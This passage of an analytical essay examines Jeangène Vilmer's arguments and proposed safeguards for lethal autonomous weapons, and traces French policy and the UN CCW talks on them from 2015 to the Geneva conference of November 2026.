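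Jeangène Vilmer is right that banning the weapons or allowing them could be a mistake, since a ban might lead to deaths that better weapons would have prevented. But equal ignorance about the two risks does not settle who has the burden of proof. He inferred that there was insufficient reason for a ban, which puts the burden on those who want one, whereas the Arkin test puts it on those who want to deploy the weapons. He did not consider a moratorium until a weapon had passed the test, which would have respected both burdens, although the UN rapporteur had asked for moratoria in 2013. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes a more modest claim, that we should continue research and not ban the weapons "at least not now".

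Waiting also has a drawback, as Jeangène Vilmer recognised in 2012 when he warned about commercial demand. He left that warning out of the 2014 article. Simpson and Müller defend killer robots, but they saw "special merit" in settling the question before the technology exists, because people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have.

Jeangène Vilmer's practical premises support his case less than he wanted, because most of them also apply to his own proposal. Armed groups would ignore voluntary safeguards as readily as a treaty, and inspectors could verify neither. His argument about states disobeying a ban is stronger, because a state that ignores a guideline damages the law less than one that breaks a treaty. Lucas, who expected a ban to be unenforceable, preferred professional guidelines. A ban on letting weapons choose human targets need not affect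 civilian technology such as self-driving cars. The 1995 protocol, for example, prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but still allows surgeons and surveyors to use lasers.

### The safeguards and a tank in a schoolyard

Jeangène Vilmer relied first on existing law. He wrote that a weapon that could not comply with IHL would never enter service, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons and because no army wants a weapon that kills too many civilians.

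In 2012 he had trusted these reviews much less. They do not cover surveillance systems, which an army can arm later, as the United States did when it put Hellfire missiles on Predator drones after 11 September 2001. They are also complicated to interpret and carry out. It was unclear whether the duty binds states outside the protocol, including the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan. The Americans had accepted a duty to review their weapons, but he saw no sign that they would give up an advantageous weapon of doubtful legality. Landmines are a counterexample to his claim about self-interest, since armies used them for decades despite the harm to civilians.

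Jeangène Vilmer added five safeguards against unpredictable behaviour. He tested them briefly with the example of a tank parked in a schoolyard, which can be applied to all five.

An army should first use LAWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries. This makes distinction easier, because a machine can recognise a tank without being able to tell a civilian from a combatant, and it would never have to determine whether an ambulance had lost its protection. But the restriction does not solve the problem of proportionality. If a tank were in a schoolyard, the machine would still recognise it and fire. Jeangène Vilmer says that a tank may cease to be a military objective because of where it is. More precisely, it remains one, but the expected harm to the children may make the attack disproportionate.

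Jeangène Vilmer proposed limiting where LAWS are used, favouring the sea, the air and space, where there are few civilians. He thought armies would have little use for them in cities. Britain had already modified the Brimstone missile for Afghanistan so that a human chose the target. Simpson and Müller likewise favoured using LAWS in air-to-air combat, in underwater warfare and on nearly uninhabited land.

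This is his best safeguard, and it saves the children if the army keeps the weapon away from the town. But Jeangène Vilmer had doubted it in 2012. A "kill box", which confines a robot's attacks to set coordinates, fails if refugees walk past the target after someone enters them. A rule against use in populated areas is hard to apply when guerrillas and civilians live side by side. Someone also has to decide where each weapon may go. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on the American military, still found a gap in US policy on how to use LAWS, and proposed filling it with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

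Jeangène Vilmer also proposed ranking targets. His example was a Lockheed Martin system that could identify both a 9K33 anti-aircraft missile launcher and a T-72 tank but destroy only the launcher. Such a system might spare the tank in the schoolyard because it is a low priority, but it would attack a launcher parked in the same place. The ranking covers only the military value of each target, while proportionality also depends on the expected harm to civilians.

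The weapon could also stop and consult its commanders in uncertain cases. Lucas, in *Automated warfare*, describes an unmanned submarine that would contact headquarters, as a human captain would, before following a fleeing vessel into a protected marine sanctuary. This works because the sanctuary's boundary is on a chart and the mission is slow. In the schoolyard, the weapon has to detect the children before it can register any uncertainty, and a program that only compares shapes with a database may identify a tank with high confidence. If the weapon does stop for children, the enemy can protect its tanks by parking them beside schools. Jeangène Vilmer admitted that enemies could paralyse the weapons by creating unforeseen situations. Consulting headquarters also requires a working radio link, although he had listed less dependence on communications among the advantages of LAWS.

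Finally, a human could keep a veto by being able to switch off the firing function remotely. This fits the legal duty of precaution. But in the schoolyard case, the veto helps only if the operator knows about the children and has time to act. O'Connell cites Noel Sharkey's four conditions for meaningful human control: full awareness of the situation, the ability to notice unexpected changes, the power to abort, and time to deliberate. The veto provides only the power to abort. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers and exceptions. That may be enough time for an operator who is already watching the schoolyard, but not for one who first has to find out that there is a school.

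If someone is watching, however, the weapon is supervised. Jeangène Vilmer noted in 2012 that a cut-off switch for malfunctions makes the robot a human-on-the-loop weapon. He added that the operator would use the switch only after the robot had done some damage. In 2014 he tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that "unsupervised" could mean that nobody monitors the weapon, though somebody could still switch it off. But an operator who is not monitoring the weapon has no reason to switch it off. By 2022 he again accepted that a veto puts a human on the loop.

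Jeangène Vilmer wrote that all these safeguards aim at predictability, and acknowledged that this is paradoxical because autonomous weapons are by definition less predictable. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also identifies insufficient predictability as the main ethical problem with military AI. Jeangène Vilmer's solution was that armies would deploy LAWS only where they believed they could predict how the weapons would behave. Yet in 2012 he had rejected a ban on self-learning software because he thought learning was inherent in autonomy. A weapon predictable enough to satisfy him in 2014 would be hard to distinguish from the automatic systems, such as Iron Dome, that he had excluded from the debate.

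## From the article to French policy and the Geneva talks, 2015 to 2026

### A code of conduct

In July 2015, Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and others signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Jeangène Vilmer thought the letter had set off a media panic. He answered it in *Le Monde* on 17 August with a short article, *Encadrons l'usage des robots tueurs* (2015), which argues for regulating the use of killer robots. He repeated four of his five safeguards from 2014, leaving out the ranking of targets. He added a principle of subsidiarity, under which an army may use a LAWS only when a human cannot make the decision, for example because there is no time or communications have broken down.

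This was a large concession. In the same article he repeated that if LAWS can reduce the harm done by war, it would be immoral not to use them. But if tests showed that a machine killed fewer civilians than a soldier did, subsidiarity would still leave the decision to the soldier whenever he had time to make it, and more civilians would die. Someone who judges weapons by their consequences has little reason to accept that, unless he doubts the tests. The principle fits better with the deontological critics' view that a human decision to kill has some value in itself.

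The following year he described the third Geneva meeting, held from 11 to 15 April 2016, in an article more about diplomacy than ethics. Ninety-five states took part. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 14 that favoured a preemptive ban, including Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and the Holy See. Jeangène Vilmer observed that none of the 14 could build a LAWS or was likely to be able to soon, and that the states that could were the ones opposing a ban. He expected more states to oppose a ban as the technology spread.

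He therefore thought a ban very unlikely. But he thought the talks had to produce something, because otherwise states would be admitting that they had kept the subject in the CCW for years for nothing. He considered a non-binding "Geneva Document" both the most probable outcome and the best one. It would be modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which sets out states' legal obligations and good practices concerning private military and security companies. He had first suggested this parallel in a foreign ministry note of July 2014, five months before *Terminator Ethics* appeared.

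The document would contain a code of conduct. It kept most of the 2014 safeguards and the subsidiarity principle from *Le Monde*, and added three conditions:

- The autonomous mode must be limited in time and area.
- The weapon's actions must be recorded.
- Its operators must be trained in IHL.

The limits on time and area are the most useful addition. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged in 2014 that a column of refugees might pass close to a target, and this is less likely to happen in ten minutes than in ten hours. Recording would help investigators establish who was responsible, which he called possible in 2014 without explaining how.

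However, two parts of the code conflict. An operator must be able to switch off the autonomous mode, which requires a permanent link to the weapon. Jeangène Vilmer conceded that this was paradoxical, since one advantage of autonomy is that the weapon can keep operating when the enemy jams its communications. Subsidiarity makes the problem worse, because if an army may use the autonomous mode only when the link has failed or there is no time to decide, it will mostly use it when nobody can switch it off in time.

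### What France said in 2016

France's position at the April 2016 meeting was much like Jeangène Vilmer's. In the working papers he quotes, France called any preemptive ban "premature" because nobody could show that LAWS were inherently contrary to IHL. It would not rule out that autonomous systems might sometimes respect the law better than humans. It also argued that a commander would still exercise judgment when deciding where to deploy the weapon, for instance by considering whether civilians were likely to be present.

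Jeangène Vilmer and France differed on other points. He had told states not to worry about "meaningful human control", whereas France rejected the concept as vague and incompatible with full autonomy. France also promised to develop or use LAWS only if they proved to be in "perfect" conformity with international law, which is a stricter standard than the Arkin test.

The most important difference was the definition. France considered a weapon a LAWS only if it was fully autonomous, with no communication or control link to the chain of command. It also had to be mobile and able to learn by itself. Jeangène Vilmer had called full autonomy a false problem in 2014 and described how states used such definitions to make the subject disappear. In 2016 he called the French definition "very precise, and therefore restrictive" but did not repeat his earlier criticism.

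France also said that a weapon cut off from its commanders would have no military use. If so, France would give up nothing useful by accepting a ban on such weapons, and it is odd to call a ban premature. France may have feared that negotiators would widen the definition once they started drafting. It had wanted the meeting's recommendations to describe LAWS as fully autonomous, but they did not.

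The similarities do not show that Jeangène Vilmer shaped French policy. He had worked in the foreign ministry, so he could have influenced its thinking or been influenced by it.

### The Defence Ethics Committee's opinion

French leaders then rejected LAWS in stronger terms while continuing to prefer non-binding rules. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Jeangène Vilmer quotes President Emmanuel Macron as saying in 2018 that he was "categorically opposed" to these weapons because they would abolish all accountability. In April 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, promised that Terminator would not parade on Bastille Day.

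Later in 2019, the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm, among other things, that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. The principles are not binding. Jeangène Vilmer saw them as a step towards his code of conduct.

In January 2020 Parly asked a new Defence Ethics Committee for its opinion. Its 18 members included generals, officials, engineers and academics. Jeangène Vilmer, then director of IRSEM, was a member, as was Catherine Tessier, who had criticised the 2015 open letter with Ganascia. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, dated 29 April 2021, divides the weapons into two categories.

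A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can change its own operating rules, especially those for attacking targets, and go beyond the framework that people set for it. It can act without a commander first assessing the situation. With a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS, or SALIA in French), the commander assesses the situation, then assigns the weapon tasks limited in time and space, which may include identifying and attacking targets. A PALWS must also have safeguards against failure and misuse.

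A PALWS may therefore choose a target and fire without human approval. The committee is concerned with who sets the rules rather than who decides on each attack, so its standard is much looser than the meaningful human control that campaigners want. In July 2020 two members of the French parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, had defined a LAWS more broadly, as a weapon that chooses and engages a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Their definition is close to Jeangène Vilmer's of 2014. The Defence Ethics Committee cited the parliamentarians' definition but adopted the narrower one.

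The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export LAWS. It argued that LAWS would break the chain of command, violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, offer no assurance of complying with IHL, and contradict military ethics. It still considered research necessary so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy's LAWS.

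The committee accepted PALWS on conditions grouped under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. For each mission, commanders must set the targets, the limits of time and space, and the rules of engagement, and only they may change the targets. The weapon must have a means of emergency deactivation, its operators must be trained, and lawyers must review it again whenever an upgrade might affect its legality. Much of this resembles the 2016 code of conduct, but the committee did not adopt subsidiarity. It saw speed, precision and endurance as good reasons to use a PALWS, even when a human could have made the decision.

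The boundary between the categories is less firm than it appears from the definitions. The committee allowed for a PALWS with learning software that can change its rules during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. It also wrote that commanders might, in exceptional cases, accept letting a weapon override its specifications. Little except a commander's approval would separate such a weapon from a LAWS.

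### One weapon under three definitions

In 2021, Jeangène Vilmer listed several existing weapons that could count as PALWS, including the Israeli Harop. The Harop is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with an explosive charge that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator can pick the target through a camera link, or the Harop can home in on radar emissions by itself.

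An unsupervised Harop clearly meets every part of Jeangène Vilmer's 2014 definition of a LAWS, except perhaps the requirement that it adapt to a changing environment. He could have argued in 2014 that it does not adapt because, like Iron Dome, it always reacts to the same kind of signal. But in 2021 he distinguished autonomous weapons from automated ones by their ability to adapt, and he classed the Harop as autonomous. If he was right to do so, an unsupervised Harop is a LAWS by his 2014 definition, and the weapons he said in 2014 did not yet exist were already on sale.

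The French definition of 2016 excludes the Harop because it has a communication link to its operators and does not teach itself new behaviour. The 2021 definition excludes it because commanders choose the area, the time and the type of target, and the Harop cannot rewrite those instructions. Even if the enemy jammed the link, the Harop would not become a LAWS, because it still could not change its own rules.

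The Harop, in the same mode, thus moved from a category that he wanted to regulate to one that France accepts under conditions. The change of definition did not reduce the danger to civilians, since the Harop is just as likely to kill children if an enemy puts a radar next to their school.

Jeangène Vilmer anticipated the objection that France had defined LAWS as something "nobody ever wanted" and, by rejecting LAWS, was making the more realistic PALWS respectable. He called this concern legitimate, but replied that the committee had intended to add intellectual rigour, not to legitimise any weapon. People assume that a weapon is either autonomous or not, he wrote, but armies will introduce autonomy by degrees. He argued that the PALWS category directs attention to the weapons that matter, and that their legitimacy depends on the conditions.

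The reply is partly convincing. The committee did spend most of its opinion on PALWS, and its conditions would rule out careless uses of them. But the objection is about the effect of the definition, which the committee's good intentions do not change. A treaty banning LAWS as the committee defines them would not affect any weapon he listed. The conditions for PALWS are recommendations to one country's defence ministry, which can ignore them.

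The Defence Ethics Committee also wrote that using LAWS would undermine "the dignity of French soldiers", although Jeangène Vilmer had accused opponents of LAWS of leaving dignity undefined. Unlike the campaigners' claim, this one concerns the people who use the weapon, not the people it kills. It has some basis in French law, since the committee lists honour and dignity among the obligations in the military's rules of discipline. But the committee did not explain why using a LAWS would undermine a soldier's dignity if using a PALWS that selects and kills its targets unaided would not. Jeangène Vilmer was one of 18 members and may not have chosen the phrase, though he quoted a similar one in his own article without objecting.

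### French policy after 2021

France chaired the CCW's December 2021 review conference, which ended without consensus on new rules. In 2022 it joined Germany and other European states in a two-tier proposal. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. France had thus dropped its objection to prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, but the prohibition it supported covered only the narrow category it had already renounced.

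The ethics committee addressed the subject again in January 2025, after Jeangène Vilmer had left it. Its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* covers everything from translation to targeting, and warns against confusing military AI with autonomous weapons. The committee wrote that decisions about risk must remain human, but that the acceptable level of automation depends on circumstances. It held that commanders should be able to adjust that level, for instance when the enemy launches so many weapons at once that people cannot respond in time. In its 2021 opinion, the committee had tried to set a boundary in the design of the weapon. The 2025 opinion leaves more to the commander's assessment during the fighting, which is harder for an outsider to check.

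The committee pointed to Ukraine and the Near East, where armies already use AI systems in large-scale combat. This does not show that they use LAWS, because a program that sorts images or suggests targets leaves the attack to a human. There is little direct evidence that they do. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in a few instances in conflict zones, but not widely. Activists have an interest in showing that the problem is real, but that would also have given them reason to claim wider use. If they are right, Jeangène Vilmer's 2014 assumption that there is no experience of these weapons to learn from no longer holds. France could still say that LAWS do not exist, because a drone can strike independently without being able to change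 its own rules.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW states told their group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could be binding or non-binding. The Netherlands chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September 2026 the member states accepted a non-binding framework text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough.

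The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. France, which had brought the subject to the CCW in 2013, was not among the seven, although this does not show that it opposed their proposal. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

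Because the CCW works by consensus, the 98 could not outvote them. The talks ran through the night and ended early on Saturday 21 November, a day late. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left its legal force open. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said they would start drafting over the next two years, The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement. ABC News also quoted Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International as saying the states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

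Ten years after Jeangène Vilmer made his forecast, there is still no ban, and the powers that can build these weapons are still the main obstacle. The guiding principles of 2019 and the framework text of 2026 are non-binding, as he expected, but neither is yet the Geneva Document he had in mind. He also predicted that campaigners would take the subject to other forums where they had better prospects. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has since adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of one of them.

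Jeangène Vilmer did not foresee how many governments would come to want binding rules. The rise from 14 states to 98 overstates the change, because the 14 wanted a preemptive ban, while the 98 support a binding instrument, which could prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others. A treaty that limited where, when and against which targets armies may use these weapons would contain much of his own code of conduct, in the legal form he had advised against.
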